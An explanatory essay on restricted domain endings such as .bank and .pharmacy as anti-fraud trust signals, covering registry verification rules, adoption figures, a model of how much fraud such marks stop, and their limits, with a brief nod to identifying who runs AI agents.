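# Restricted domains such as .bank and .pharmacy as trust signals, and what they imply for marks on AI agents

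## How a verified address is meant to protect people

Restricted domains, such as .bank and .pharmacy, are parts of the internet's address system open only to registrants who meet a condition, like holding a banking or pharmacy licence. They are appealing because, if only a real bank can hold a name ending in .bank, anyone who sees that ending can conclude that a real bank runs the site. People can draw the same kind of inference from other positive marks (signs that something has passed a check). Online shops have paid for seals to put on their pages, browsers for years showed a padlock beside the address, and some browsers also displayed the name of a company that had proved its legal identity. The problem of knowing who is behind a service has come up again with AI agents, which are AI systems that browse, write messages or buy things for someone, since a person who deals with one cannot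 easily tell who runs it.

The people who set up these checks want to reduce fraud and impersonation. But a check could keep every fraudster out of a domain while the public loses as much money as before. The reasons involve how addresses work, who sells them and what fraudsters do with them.

### Addresses and the people who sell them

In the address accounts.google.com, the letters after the last dot, "com", are the top-level domain, "google" is the name registered under it, and "accounts" is a label that the holder of google.com added without asking anyone. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, a paper by Google researchers on how browsers show who owns a site, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) call the registered name together with its ending the "registrable domain". Here that is google.com, but it would be google.co.uk where the ending has two parts. They write that users making a security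 decision should usually look at the registrable domain, because whoever controls it can typically control everything beneath it. Labels further to the left don't prove who controls the address. For example, larkmoor.com.signin-help.net contains the name of a bank (Larkmoor is invented), but it belongs to whoever registered signin-help.net.

Each top-level domain has a registry, which keeps the master list of names and, as ICANN's *Domain Name Industry* explains, sets the rules for registering there. Registries mostly leave selling names to registrars. The person or organisation that holds a name is the registrant. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a non-profit founded in 1998 that coordinates the system and holds contracts with registries and registrars. It describes its own role as very limited, and disclaims responsibility for financial transactions, spam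 and website content.

Verisign's *Domain Name Industry Brief Quarterly Report* (2026) counted 401.6 million registered names at the end of June 2026. According to ICANN's *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023), more than two thousand accredited registrars, along with their resellers, sell these names, and each registrant must supply a name, postal address, email address and phone number. These contact details do not show that a buyer who asks for larkmoor-accounts.com has anything to do with Larkmoor.

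### Open, sponsored and restricted domains

Anyone can register a name in an open domain such as .com. Sponsored domains were an early exception. According to ICANN's *What is a "Sponsored TLD"?*, a sponsor represents the community that a domain most affects and makes many of the policy decisions about it. RIPE's *New TLDs*, an old slide from the European network operators' forum, lists .aero, .coop and .museum as examples and contrasts them with the unsponsored .biz, .info, .name and .pro. ICANN no longer uses the term "sponsored" for new applications and names the "community" domain as the closest equivalent.

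Restricted domains vary widely in strictness. ICANN's *Module 7 String and Application Evaluation Procedures*, part of the rulebook for organisations that applied in 2026 to run new top-level domains, requires a community domain to have rules on who may register and which names they may choose. The standard requirements are weaker for endings that belong to licensed trades, such as .cash, .bet and .care. The registrant must declare that it holds any necessary licence and report any material change to it. If somebody complains that a licence looks false, the registry "should consult" the relevant national authority. These standard terms don't require anyone to check the licence before the name goes live. A registry may choose to do more, and the one behind .bank does check buyers before accepting them. But an ending that sounds regulated may mean only that the registrant has declared it holds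 any necessary licence.

ICANN also limits what these contracts can cover. It will accept a registry's extra commitments about who is eligible to register, but will reject any that would leave ICANN enforcing restrictions on content. For open and restricted domains alike, its standard contract requires terms that forbid phishing and fraud, with suspension of the name as a possible penalty. Restricted domains differ in that applicants must pass an eligibility check before they can register a name.

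Many more domain endings are on the way, few of them with compulsory entry rules. *New gTLD 2026* (2026), a digest of ICANN's figures by the domain-services company CaptainDNS, lists 1,610 applications still proceeding in November 2026, 16 of them for community domains. The most contested ending on the list published in October was .agent, with thirteen applications, including some from companies owned by Google, Meta and OpenAI. ICANN had not yet launched any of the new endings.

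### What a website certificate proves

A website certificate is a digital file that lets a browser encrypt its connection to a site and confirm that it has reached the address it asked for. Certificates are issued by companies or non-profits known as certificate authorities (CAs). Most sites use a domain-validated certificate, for which the authority checks only that the applicant controls the address. Aas (2015), writing as head of the organisation behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, explains in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that such a certificate ties an encryption key to a domain and carries no information about the site's reputation, its safety or its owner's real-world identity. A fraudster who buys larkmoor-accounts.com can therefore get a certificate for it, and visitors' passwords will be encrypted on their way to the fraudster. Authorities will have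 to repeat the check more often under CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the standard agreed between certificate authorities and browser makers, which cut the maximum life of a certificate to 200 days in March 2026 and will cut it to 47 days by March 2029. The repeated checks still won't establish who the owner is. Some other certificates do require checks on the owner, and the most thorough kind, extended validation (EV), ties the address to a legal entity.

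### A phishing attack, and where the address comes in

Phishing means impersonating a trusted organisation to obtain passwords, money or data. A fraudster who wants to get into the accounts of Larkmoor's customers needs somewhere to put a fake page. The fraudster can register a lookalike domain, such as larkmoor-accounts.com, or break into an honest business's website and hide the page there. *Statistical Analysis of DNS Abuse in gTLDs*, by Korczyński, Wullink and colleagues, calls the first kind of domain maliciously registered and the second compromised. An entry check directly affects only malicious registration, because the owner of a hacked site may have passed every check.

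Next the fraudster obtains a domain-validated certificate, copies Larkmoor's login page and sends thousands of messages warning recipients that their accounts will close tonight. A customer taps the link, sees a page that looks right, and types in a password and perhaps the one-time code the bank has just texted. The fraudster enters them on the real site and moves the money.

Suppose Larkmoor now moves its website to larkmoor.bank and tells its customers. The fraudster tries to buy larkmoor-accounts.bank, but the registry refuses, so he buys larkmoor-accounts.com instead. As before, he gets a certificate, copies the bank's page and sends out messages, and a customer taps the link. The .bank ending can protect that customer only if, in the few seconds between the page loading and typing, the customer remembers that Larkmoor's address ends in .bank, sees that this one does not, and leaves.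 Thompson and colleagues describe the same reasoning behind EV certificates, where a visitor to an impostor's site "might notice that there is no EV indicator" and draw the right conclusion.

Some frauds don't involve a web address at all, such as when a caller talks a customer into reading out a code. And if an attacker breaks into larkmoor.bank itself, the address still ends in .bank even though the wrong person is behind the site.

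### The chain behind a positive mark

For a mark to stop a fraud, five things have to go right:

- Genuine organisations use it. Call the share of frauds that imitate an organisation using the mark *u*.
- Fraudsters cannot get it. Call the probability that the entry check keeps a fraudster out *b*.
- Users know to expect it. Call the share of targeted people who know that this organisation carries the mark *e*.
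- They notice when it is missing, with probability *s*.
- Having noticed, they walk away, with probability *w*.

The share of frauds that the mark stops is then roughly

u × b × e × s × w.

The registry directly controls *b* and little else. In controlling *b*, a restricted domain has an advantage over certificates. Aas pointed out that attackers turned away by one careful certificate authority can try others until they find a lax one, so the system is only as strict as its laxest authority. A restricted domain has one registry and one set of entry rules, so *b* can come close to 1 if that registry is careful.

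The factor *e* requires customers to know that Larkmoor in particular has moved to .bank, not just that some banks use it. If most honest banks still have .com addresses, a .com address is no sign of fraud, and a customer who treated it as one would keep abandoning real banks.

Some invented numbers show how the chain behaves. Let a fifth of frauds imitate organisations that use the mark (u = 0.2), and let the entry check be perfect (b = 1). Say that 30% of the people targeted know to expect the mark, half of those notice that it is missing, and 80% of those who notice walk away. The result is

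0.2 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

Out of 1,000 frauds that would otherwise have succeeded, 200 imitate an organisation with the mark. In 60 of those the target knows to expect the mark, in 30 the target also notices that it is missing, and in 24 the target leaves. The other 976 frauds succeed, although no fraudster got into the domain. Tightening the entry rules further would not prevent any more frauds, because *b* is already 1. Doubling the number of people who know to expect the mark would double the share of frauds prevented, from 2.4% to 4.8%.

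The mark could stop far more fraud if software did the checking. Suppose a mail program or browser holds a list of organisations that use the mark and blocks any page that imitates one of them from an address without it. If the software makes no mistakes, *e*, *s* and *w* all become 1, and the result is 0.2 × 1 = 20%. The mark now stops 200 frauds in 1,000 instead of 24, and the other 800 imitate organisations that do not use it. This assumes that the software can recognise an imitation, which is hard in practice. Some of the benefit is also available without a restricted domain. A password manager that fills in a password only at the address where the user saved it will not fill it in at larkmoor-accounts.com, whether the real bank uses larkmoor.com or larkmoor.bank.

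The product is exact if each factor describes only the cases that got past the one before, so that *s*, for example, is the rate of noticing among people who already know what to look for. Multiplying averages from separate surveys assumes that the factors are independent, and they probably are not. People who know about domain endings may also read addresses more closely. If their rate of noticing were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the 2.4% would rise to about 3.8%. Fraudsters may also target people who are hurried or confused, and with *s* at 0.2 the figure falls to about 1%. Adoption and awareness are also likely to rise together, since people don't learn to expect a mark that they hardly ever see. If *u* rose from 0.2 to 0.8 and *e* rose with it from 0.3 to 0.6, the share stopped would reach 19.2%, which is eight times the starting figure, although adoption only quadrupled.

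The formula also leaves out what fraudsters do after they are blocked. Someone who finds Larkmoor's customers harder to fool can imitate a bank that has not adopted the mark, or switch to phone calls. This shift to easier targets or methods is called displacement. If half of the 200 frauds that the software blocked succeeded in another form, the true number prevented would be 100. The formula also cannot give a negative result, although a mark can do harm. The mark may make victims more trusting of a fraudster who gets past the check or hacks a site that carries it.

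### A clean space and a protected user

Discussions of trust marks often confuse a clean space with a protected user. A space is clean when the names inside it are free of abuse, while a user is protected if the space's existence makes that user less likely to suffer harm. In the first worked example, the restricted domain is completely clean, but 97.6% of frauds still go through because they happen elsewhere. A less clean space can protect users better. If the registry lets in one fraudster in ten, *b* falls to 0.9. If software also does the checking, the share of frauds stopped is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, compared with 2.4% in the first example, where hardly anyone looks for the domain's ending.

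Showing that a domain is clean also takes different evidence from showing that its users are protected. A researcher can check whether it is clean by counting the names in it that appear on lists of phishing or malware sites and comparing the rate with that of open domains. Checking whether users are protected requires evidence from outside the domain on whether customers' losses fell at organisations that adopted the mark, relative to similar organisations that did not, and whether the fraud simply moved to those others.

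## .bank and .insurance

fTLD Registry Services, the registry for both .bank and .insurance, exists only to run those two domains. A coalition of banks, insurers and trade associations founded it, led by two American industry groups, the American Bankers Association (ABA) and the Financial Services Roundtable. According to American Banker's *Effort to Give Banks New Domain Names Is an Uphill Battle*, applying to ICANN for a new ending cost $185,000 in fees alone, and fTLD's endorsers included PNC, U.S. Bancorp, BB&T, BBVA, Allstate and State Farm.

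fTLD explains in ICANN's *gTLD use case* on .bank that criminals target finance more than most sectors and that it wanted an ending only the banking community could use. ICANN's application record shows that fTLD beat a competing bid for .bank. Other financial endings from the same round had much looser rules, and Bourne notes in *Fraud in Financial Services New TLDs Less Prominent* that .loan and .fund launched with minimal requirements for buyers. fTLD signed its contract for .bank in September 2014 and opened the domain in May 2015, and .insurance followed in 2016. Two trade groups, the ABA and the Bank Policy Institute, now oversee fTLD.

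fTLD also told ICANN that it and its investors had profited from .bank. That doesn't make its figures wrong, but most of the published figures about the domain come from fTLD itself, from registrars that sell the names, or from trade journalists quoting one of them.

### Getting a name

fTLD's *Registrant Eligibility Policy* (2024) opens .bank names to chartered, government-regulated retail banks and savings associations, to their holding companies and trade associations, and, if fTLD's board approves, to regulators. It defines a retail bank as one that takes deposits from residents of the country that supervises it and has deposit insurance and access to emergency loans from the central bank. The policy excludes offshore banks, cryptocurrency companies, payment apps, electronic money institutions, payday lenders and other financial companies that aren't banks. These exclusions keep the meaning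 of .bank simple, but they leave out many services that hold people's money and that a fraudster could imitate just as easily.

Suppose Larkmoor, the invented bank from earlier, wants larkmoor.bank. One of its employees applies to fTLD, giving the bank's legal name and address, its regulator and the ID number that the regulator assigned to it. fTLD may also ask for charter documents or other proof. It then checks three things:

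- Larkmoor is eligible.
- The employee has the bank's authority to register the name. fTLD's *How & Why .Bank is More Secure Than Your Current Domain* describes confirming this with the bank's top executives, and nic.ru's *How long does the domain name verification and/or registration take?* mentions a phone call or email to establish that the applicant is a full-time employee.
- The name matches Larkmoor's legal name or one of its brands.

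The second check is meant to stop fraudsters posing as a real bank, and the third stops one real bank from taking another's name. If Larkmoor passes, fTLD sends it a digital token, which it takes to one of fTLD's approved registrars (there were 36 in 2022). Larkmoor can't hide its details behind a privacy service, as holders of ordinary names often do. According to *BANK Domains*, a guide from DNSimple, one of the registrars, the registry also locks every name, so any later change needs a code emailed to the registrant.

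Openprovider's *New verification process .bank and .insurance* explains that the security company Symantec originally did the checks, starting when a customer ordered a name, and that from 18 April 2018 the registry, fTLD, did them itself, before the order. The change probably did not close a security gap. Schwartz, the head of fTLD, notes in the slides *fTLD Registrant Verification* that the registry has always held new names as pending, and says that checking has become more automated since it came in-house.

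fTLD repeats the check every year, according to Schwartz, while DNSimple gives the interval as two years or the next renewal, whichever comes first. The two accounts agree for any name that its holder renews annually. A change to the registrant's organisation name also triggers a full re-check.

A .bank ending doesn't always mean a bank runs the site. fTLD used to admit companies that supply services to banks, and it let existing ones keep their names when it closed that category. They may not use those names for their main public website or for marketing.

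fTLD is mostly responsible for enforcing the admission rules. Swinehart (2026) writes in *Registry Compliance and Safeguarding Registrants*, a letter from ICANN to fTLD, that the rules are part of fTLD's contract and that anyone who thinks a registry has broken such rules can complain to ICANN or take the case to an expert panel. ICANN also audits registries, but not every domain in every cycle. fTLD had asked for periodic audits of all community domains, and Swinehart promised only to consider the idea.

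### Protection that customers don't see

fTLD also imposes technical rules, which fTLD sets out in detail on its website. Some of them protect Larkmoor's customers even if those customers have never heard of .bank.

The simplest protection is mandatory encryption. When someone types an address without "https", a browser may first send an unencrypted request, and an attacker who controls a café's Wi-Fi can answer it with a fake page. Browsers such as Chrome have a built-in list, called the HSTS preload list, of addresses they will open only over an encrypted connection. fTLD put all of .bank on this list, so these browsers never send an unencrypted request to a .bank site and won't open a .bank site that lacks a valid certificate.

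A second group of rules covers forged email. The sender's address on an email is easy to fake, so a fraudster could write to customers as alerts@larkmoor.bank without owning that name. To prevent this, Larkmoor must publish an SPF record, which lists the servers allowed to send its mail, and a DMARC record, which contains a request that mail providers reject messages that fail authentication. Banks get 90 days of leniency when they first set up email. After that, providers that follow the request will reject the forged email before it reaches the customer.

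This did not cover names that nobody had registered. A fraudster could put larkmoor-security.bank in the sender line, and since the name didn't exist, it had no record with an instruction for mail providers to reject the message. In its *Registry Services Evaluation Policy (RSEP) Request* (2022), fTLD asked ICANN for permission to publish a default record for all of .bank, with an instruction to reject any such message. Schwartz's slides from early 2024 list this as a feature of .bank. It matters more in .bank than in .com, because a customer who has learned to trust the ending might trust a forged address that uses it.

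The remaining rules protect the system that translates a name into the location of a server. Larkmoor must sign its entries in that system with DNSSEC, a standard that lets networks detect forged answers that would send visitors to the wrong server. This helps only customers whose internet provider, or other address-lookup service, checks the signatures. The servers that hold these entries must also have names ending in .bank, and the bank's suppliers must meet the relevant rules. fTLD checks compliance daily and reports failures to registrars weekly and to registrants monthly.

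All these rules make it harder to forge or hijack an address that ends in .bank, but they don't affect larkmoor-accounts.com. The fraudster who owns that name can publish valid email records for it, and his messages will pass every check because they come from the address they show.

Most of the protections of .bank are also available on other domains. According to the news site BTW Media, a bank can sign its DNS records, enforce encryption and reject forged email on a .com domain that costs about $10 a year. On .bank these measures are compulsory and someone outside the bank monitors them, so the benefit depends on how many of them the bank would otherwise have neglected.

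### How many banks use it

Banks bought .bank names quickly. In October 2015, TheDomains' *36% Of All US Banks Have Purchased a .Bank Domain Name* (2015) reported that 2,465 American banks had one. By the end of November, 2,534 American banks held 5,165 names, and another 560 were registered abroad, according to CircleID's *Over 5000 .BANK Domain Names Registered by US Banks* (2015). But few banks used them. Banker & Tradesman's *Quietly Purchased, Not Yet Implemented* found that 170 of 2,594 American owners, about one in fifteen, had moved to their .bank address by the end of July 2016. *If It's Not .bank, It's Not My Bank* (Schiff, 2019), a banking magazine article by a member of fTLD's staff, put the number that had left .com at about 500.

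fTLD's latest published count of banks appears to be from October 2024. Its *Bank Domain Delivers Unparalleled Cybersecurity For Banks* (2024) gives 866 banks worldwide, 809 of them in the United States. That is 18% of the 4,487 insured American banks listed for the end of 2024 in FRED's *Income and Expense* (2026), a series of official banking statistics. fTLD likewise told ICANN that, as of 31 August 2024, about 18% of American banks had moved their main banking website to .bank and about 40% owned a name. So the 866 are probably the banks that use the domain, as owners would number about 1,800 in the United States alone.

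The number of names has since fallen. Schwartz reported 4,361 in .bank and 706 in .insurance in early 2024, and BTW Media, citing registries' monthly reports to ICANN, found 4,165 and 678 in December 2025. The .bank total is now more than a quarter below its late 2015 level, partly because there are fewer banks. The share of American banks that own a .bank name has risen slightly since 2015, from 36% to 40%. Owners are also much more likely to use their names than they were then, and by 2024 almost half had moved to them.

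The American deposit insurer counted 4,238 insured banks in the second quarter of 2026 (FDIC, 2026). If 809 of them still used .bank, the share using it would be 19%, and the whole increase would be due to other banks disappearing.

The share of customers who bank at a .bank address could be well below 18%. The adopters in press coverage are mostly small, such as Lead Bank in Missouri, which had $200 million in assets. Many of the largest banks bought their own domain endings instead. 101domain's *Bank Myths*, a registrar's sales sheet, lists .chase, .citi and .barclays, along with .bbt and .bbva, although BB&T and BBVA had both endorsed fTLD's application. The first factor in the chain set out earlier was the share of frauds that imitate an organisation using the mark. Among frauds that imitate American banks, that share would be about 0.18 if fraudsters chose banks at random. It is probably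 lower, because a fake message that names a national bank will reach more of its customers than one that names a bank with three branches.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of insurers that use .insurance. BTW Media suggests that demand is weaker because people visit an insurer's website less often than their bank's, and often deal with a broker instead. This explanation fits the numbers but is a guess.

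### What the zero counts

fTLD reports that .bank has had no abuse since it opened. The statement appears in its October 2024 press release, on ICANN's website and on that of Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malicious domains. But the ICANN page quotes fTLD, and fTLD wrote the Spamhaus article, so these are three appearances of one registry's count.

The wording is "zero DNS abuse cases" in the press release and "zero confirmed cases of online abuse" on ICANN's page, where phishing, malware and spam are given as examples. ICANN uses "DNS abuse" to mean phishing, malware, networks of hijacked computers, the diversion of visitors from genuine addresses to fake sites, and spam that delivers any of these.

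In Spamhaus' *Can you .bank on this registry for security?* (2022), fTLD gives the most detail about how it reached zero. In almost seven years it had received nine reports of abuse. fTLD acts on emailed reports and on alerts from the companies that maintain blocklists, the lists of dangerous addresses that browsers and mail filters use. In all nine cases, fTLD writes, the blocklist company eventually confirmed that the alert was a mistake.

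This is better evidence than a company's unsupported assurance, since the blocklist companies were looking for abuse independently and had no reason to favour fTLD. They would probably have noticed a phishing site that ran for days in .bank, but they might have missed a thief who took over an employee's mailbox and sent a few convincing messages from a genuine .bank address. The significance of the zero also depends on how many cases an ordinary domain of four thousand names would produce.

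The count also excludes fraud committed from outside .bank against banks that use it, and lookalike names are easy to get in open domains. In September 2017, Bourne looked up the names of the world's 100 largest banks in six popular open domains, including .top and .xyz. People or companies unrelated to the banks held 346 of the 600 possible names. Most of these showed no content, but eight used a parking network that often spreads malware.

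### Whether customers are safer

A bank that moves to .bank usually keeps its .com address working. fTLD's *A Guide to Your Move to .Bank* advises banks to redirect visitors from the old site to the new one, and to set up email so that messages to the old addresses still arrive. This is sensible, since customers have bookmarks and printed statements with the old address, and a fraudster could buy the name if the bank let it lapse. But a customer can then type larkmoor.com for years and always reach the right bank, and so has little reason to become suspicious of a .com address.

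A bank's suppliers can make the signal even less reliable. American Banker's *The internet name many banks are afraid to use* reports that Lead Bank's customers saw a .bank address on its website but a different ending after they logged in, because the company that ran its core banking software had not moved to .bank. Customers of such a bank can't safely assume that any site without .bank is fake.

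No independent study appears to have tested whether banks suffer fewer impersonations or smaller fraud losses after moving to .bank, and no bank seems to have published such figures. The available evidence is testimony, such as the customer videos on Vocal Video in which bank officers praise the domain for reassuring customers and tightening security. One officer adds that it makes a community bank look as progressive as a big one. Mano Bank's *5 Years after Adopting .Bank Domain, European Customer Base Steadily Grows* is about growth and reputation. BTW Media lists evidence that would strengthen fTLD's case, including fewer calls from confused customers and less work getting fake sites taken down.

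Several hundred banks have moved at different times, so a researcher could make the comparison described earlier, between banks that moved and similar banks that did not. Matching them would be difficult because banks that choose .bank may be more careful about security in other ways, and some changed other things at the same time. Farmers & Merchants State Bank in Ohio, for example, timed its move to the launch of a new website. Without such a study, nobody has shown a benefit to customers beyond the domain itself, though this isn't evidence that .bank fails to help.

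### Why banks moved or stayed

fTLD's argument for the domain starts from human weakness. People can't or won't examine every link, it writes, and decades of training haven't changed that, so the test has to become very simple: look for ".bank". John Carlson of the ABA goes further in the 2024 press release, arguing that because criminals can't register these names, it is "very difficult to impersonate a legitimate bank".

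Carlson's conclusion doesn't follow, since a criminal can still impersonate the bank from any other address. fTLD's version is more careful. Looking for one ending is surely easier than judging whether an unfamiliar .com address is genuine, though people still have to remember to look. Schwartz was more modest before the domain existed, telling American Banker that "nothing would wipe out every threat".

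Banks that moved to .bank tended to give mixed reasons. Marty Filogamo, the marketing manager of Farmers & Merchants, compared the .bank ending to the seal that shows a bank has federal deposit insurance. Melissa Beltrame of Lead Bank wanted to strengthen security and help a small bank stand out in a new market. She likened .bank to a flu shot, which helps but doesn't stop everything. Neither bank paid much. Farmers & Merchants spent $3,500 a year on an unusually short name and $200 on related services, while Lead Bank had spent less than $10,000 in total after more than two years. BTW Media found standard names on sale for about $999 a year.

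Banks that stayed on .com often objected less to the fee than to the expense and disruption of moving. Mercantile Bank in Michigan bought several .bank names to keep others from having them, but had no plans to move because of the marketing expense and the effect on customers. Moving means changing staff email addresses, reprinting materials and explaining the new address to everyone. Farmers & Merchants had calls from customers asking where its website had gone, and Lead Bank had to stop spam filters from catching its new email. ABA Banking Journal (2015) warned that a new domain starts with no standing in search engines, although Lead Bank reported no loss in search and fTLD recommends redirects partly for this reason.

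Other banks had more urgent things to do. Shirley Inscoe, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, pointed to large projects on payment cards and faster payments. Christine Grundy of Mutual Bank in Massachusetts told Banker & Tradesman that the bank hadn't "felt any downside to the status quo". She also believed that the security rules prohibited a redirect from the old address, a step fTLD's guide now recommends. Schwartz replied that banks overestimate the difficulty of moving, and that some had found it cost less than buying the names.

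Even if moving to .bank were free, a bank would have reason to wait. VACB Community Banker (2016), a magazine for community bankers, described a chicken-and-egg dilemma in which customers will learn what .bank means only if banks use it, but banks see little need to use it while customers don't know what it means. The first banks to move pay to teach the public, and part of the benefit goes to banks that move later. A regulator or trade association could solve this by getting most banks to move together, but fTLD has relied on persuasion, and about four in five American banks have so far kept their main website on other domains.

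## .pharmacy and the market for medicines online

A fraudster who copies a bank's website has to convince customers that it is the real one, but illegal sellers of medicines often don't have to pass as licensed pharmacies. Some of their customers want a licensed pharmacy and land on the wrong site, while others accept some risk to get a drug without a prescription or at a price no local pharmacy will match. A verified domain ending may help people find a licensed pharmacy, but it gives people who are trying to avoid one no reason to stop.

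The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP) runs .pharmacy. According to ICANN's *gTLD use case .pharmacy* (2024), NABP is a non-profit whose members include the pharmacy regulators of all fifty American states and ten Canadian provinces. NABP wants people to recognise .pharmacy as the sign of a legitimate pharmacy or other health business.

### What NABP checks

A business that wants a .pharmacy name must first pass NABP's Healthcare Merchant Accreditation, which lasts a year. The business then uses a token from the registry to buy the name, as banks do for .bank, according to NABP's *Pharmacy Registry*.

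NABP's *Eligibility Requirements and Standards* lists ten standards. The most demanding requires a business to hold licences both where it operates and wherever its customers live. A pharmacy in Manitoba that posts heart pills to a patient in Ohio would need whatever licence Ohio requires. The business must also obey all applicable law, dispense prescription drugs only on a valid prescription, protect patients' data and have no serious disciplinary record. It may serve only the United States and countries that have an agreement with NABP on evaluating applicants.

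Under three more standards, the website must give a working street address and phone number, it must not mislead users, and the registration details of the main domain must be accurate and public. The last standard extends all the others to the applicant's affiliates. NABP defines affiliates broadly enough to include a company that shares a street address with the applicant, and any website the applicant links to.

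Drug makers, wholesalers, pharmacy schools, patient groups and some law firms can also apply for a .pharmacy domain, so a site with this ending may not sell medicines. Reviewers check the applicant's documents and website but normally do not visit the premises.

### From a seal to a domain

NABP began certifying internet pharmacies in 1999, with a seal called VIPPS (Verified Internet Pharmacy Practice Sites) that approved pharmacies could display. More than 80 had it by 2013, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *NABP is on its way to owning the .pharmacy domain suffix*. Any website can copy the seal, but an illegal seller can't add .pharmacy to its own address. In CircleID's *A Safe Pharmacy Environment in the Digital Age*, Carmen Catizone, then NABP's director, gives the ease of copying as the reason for requiring every VIPPS pharmacy to register and use a .pharmacy name.

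NABP has since renamed both programmes. The .pharmacy programme became Healthcare Merchant Accreditation in 2022, and VIPPS is now Digital Pharmacy Accreditation. According to NABP's *Digital Pharmacy Accreditation*, the latter lasts three years and costs between $12,400 and $17,956. It does include an inspection of the premises. In August 2026, NABP's *Digital Pharmacy* still required an active .pharmacy name during the application and throughout the accreditation.

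A pharmacy can meet the rule without giving up its old address, because NABP asks only that the new name lead to the approved website. Patients can therefore look up a pharmacy by typing its name followed by .pharmacy and seeing whether the real site opens (PharmacyChecker, 2019). This works even if the pharmacy usually trades under .com, but only for patients who know the method and think to use it.

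NABP calls .pharmacy a "fraud-proof" seal, but, as with .bank, that is true only of the domain ending, not of the content of sites that use it.

### How many names are in use

NABP had approved 327 .pharmacy names by the end of June 2015, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *NABP updates rogue-pharmacy data and its .pharmacy programs* (2015). In CircleID's *Enough With Blacklisting Online Pharmacies, Isn't It Time to Consider White Lists?* (2018), Ronald Andruff, who once ran the .travel registry, counted 505 names, 258 of them not in use. The latest published figure appears to be "more than 600", which NABP gave to ICANN in 2024. There seems to be no count since 2018 of how many are in use.

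NABP told ICANN that .pharmacy names cover more than half of American pharmacy premises, which is possible because one name can cover a whole chain. *The Standard for Patient Protection Online* (Levine, 2018), a presentation by the registry's manager, lists CVS, Rite Aid and the mail-order company Express Scripts among the holders. These are some of the largest companies in the trade, whereas most adopters of .bank are small.

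The share of online pharmacies with a .pharmacy name is harder to estimate. *Using the advantages and avoiding the risks* (Persson, Troein and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the Alliance for Safe Online Pharmacies (ASOP), a campaigning non-profit, that about 35,000 websites sell medicines at any time and more than 95% of them are illegal. By that estimate, at most about 1,750 are legal. If all 600 .pharmacy names belonged to different online pharmacies, they would cover about a third of the legal sites, but the true share is lower because some names belong to drug makers and other organizations that don't sell to patients.

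### What the 95% figure counts

NABP began reviewing websites that sell prescription drugs in 2008. By June 2015 it had reviewed 11,015 and put 10,588 of them, or 96%, on its "not recommended" list. Another 257 looked legitimate from their pages and registration details, and NABP had approved the other 170. Earlier reports gave a failure rate of about 97%. In the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *Pharmacy Domain Signals Safety on the Web*, Catizone cites a later report that found 95% of 11,873 sites out of compliance.

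The total is cumulative. NABP (2015) says that some of the sites it had reviewed might since have closed, and that its figures are "a representative sampling" of the previous seven years, not a count of every illegal seller. The total had grown by only 257 in about a year, so the 2015 percentage mostly describes sites NABP had reviewed earlier and would barely change if the market suddenly improved.

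Sites were tested for compliance with American law and practice standards. The Manitoba pharmacy would fail for mailing pills to Ohio without the right licence, and so would a site selling chalk as medicine. Most failures were more serious than a missing licence, though. Pharmaceutical Commerce reports that 85% of the failing sites, about 9,000, didn't require a valid American prescription. The other 1,600 or so failed only for other reasons.

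Even a perfect count of illegal sites would not measure harm, because some sites have far more customers than others. Suppose 95 illegal sites each receive 10 orders a month while five legal ones each receive 10,000. The illegal sites would make up 95% of sellers but receive less than 2% of orders. The real distribution could be better or worse, and NABP's reviews can't show which. To estimate harm, researchers would also need to know what the parcels contained and what happened to the people who took the medicines.

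### Harm to patients

Recent evidence of harm is patchy, and much of it comes from Britain, where demand for weight-loss injections has attracted criminals. The National Pharmacy Association's *One in 10 online pharmacies have websites or social media cloned* (2026) reports a survey in which one in ten online pharmacies had found their website or social media copied in the past year, and two in five had seen patients unknowingly buy weight-loss drugs from unregulated sellers. One pharmacy learned that it had been copied only when a patient came to it about a counterfeit pen of the weight-loss drug Mounjaro. The patient had paid a quarter of the usual price and felt no effect.

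The survey covered 100 pharmacies, and the association that ran it was lobbying for stronger safeguards at the time. It measured how many pharmacies had encountered the problem, not how many patients had. Other cases are simply theft. C+D's *Warning over fake online pharmacies after patient report* describes a patient who received no medicine from fake pharmacies, which a hospital group then reported to the police.

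Doctors and pharmacists see some of the results. *A critical review on the availability of substandard and falsified medicines online* summarises a Swedish survey of 100 general practitioners and 100 emergency doctors, more than a third of whom had suspected a patient of taking illegal or falsified medicines. According to *Assessing knowledge, attitudes, and practices and demand-side interventions*, about 6% of the American pharmacists in a 2021 survey knew of patients who had had bad experiences with drugs from online pharmacies. Neither figure is enough to calculate a rate of injury.

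No study appears to have tested whether .pharmacy reduced any of this harm. British pharmacies have been able to register .pharmacy addresses for years, and the drugstore chain Superdrug had one in 2018, yet criminals still copy pharmacy sites there. The copying might have been worse without the domain, but few people in Britain seem to know about it. In April 2026 the National Pharmacy Association, which represents 6,000 pharmacies, asked the government to introduce a "new" .pharmacy domain, similar to .gov. It may have had an official British scheme in mind, but its statement doesn't mention that the domain already exists.

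American pharmacists also know little about the help available. The 2021 survey, published in *Medicine Access @ Point of Care* and publicised by NABP, found that 58% of pharmacists lacked confidence in identifying illegal sites and advising patients about them, and that 75% were unfamiliar with the resources meant to help people find safe ones. According to NABP, fewer than 60% could correctly judge whether a web page was legitimate. The questionnaire went out by email and 347 pharmacists answered at least one question, so those interested in the subject may be over-represented, which would mean that pharmacists as a whole know even less. The resources included more than .pharmacy, but if most pharmacists don't know them, few patients are likely to.

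A valid licence doesn't guarantee good care either. Only 71% of the online pharmacies that Britain's regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), inspected between 2019 and 2022 met all its standards, compared with 85% of pharmacies overall, according to Pharmacy Business' *GPhC advises pharmacists to meet regulatory standard to curb risks*. All of these pharmacies were registered, so those that fell short would still have qualified for a mark that shows only registration.

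### The licensed pharmacies that can't get in

The main objection to .pharmacy is that it conflates legality with safety. Medicines are often much cheaper in Canada and elsewhere than in the United States. A licensed Canadian pharmacy may sell the same medicine as an American one, but if it ships that medicine to Americans without the licences NABP demands, it can't register a .pharmacy domain. An American who has learned to trust only .pharmacy sites will then avoid it as they would a counterfeiter.

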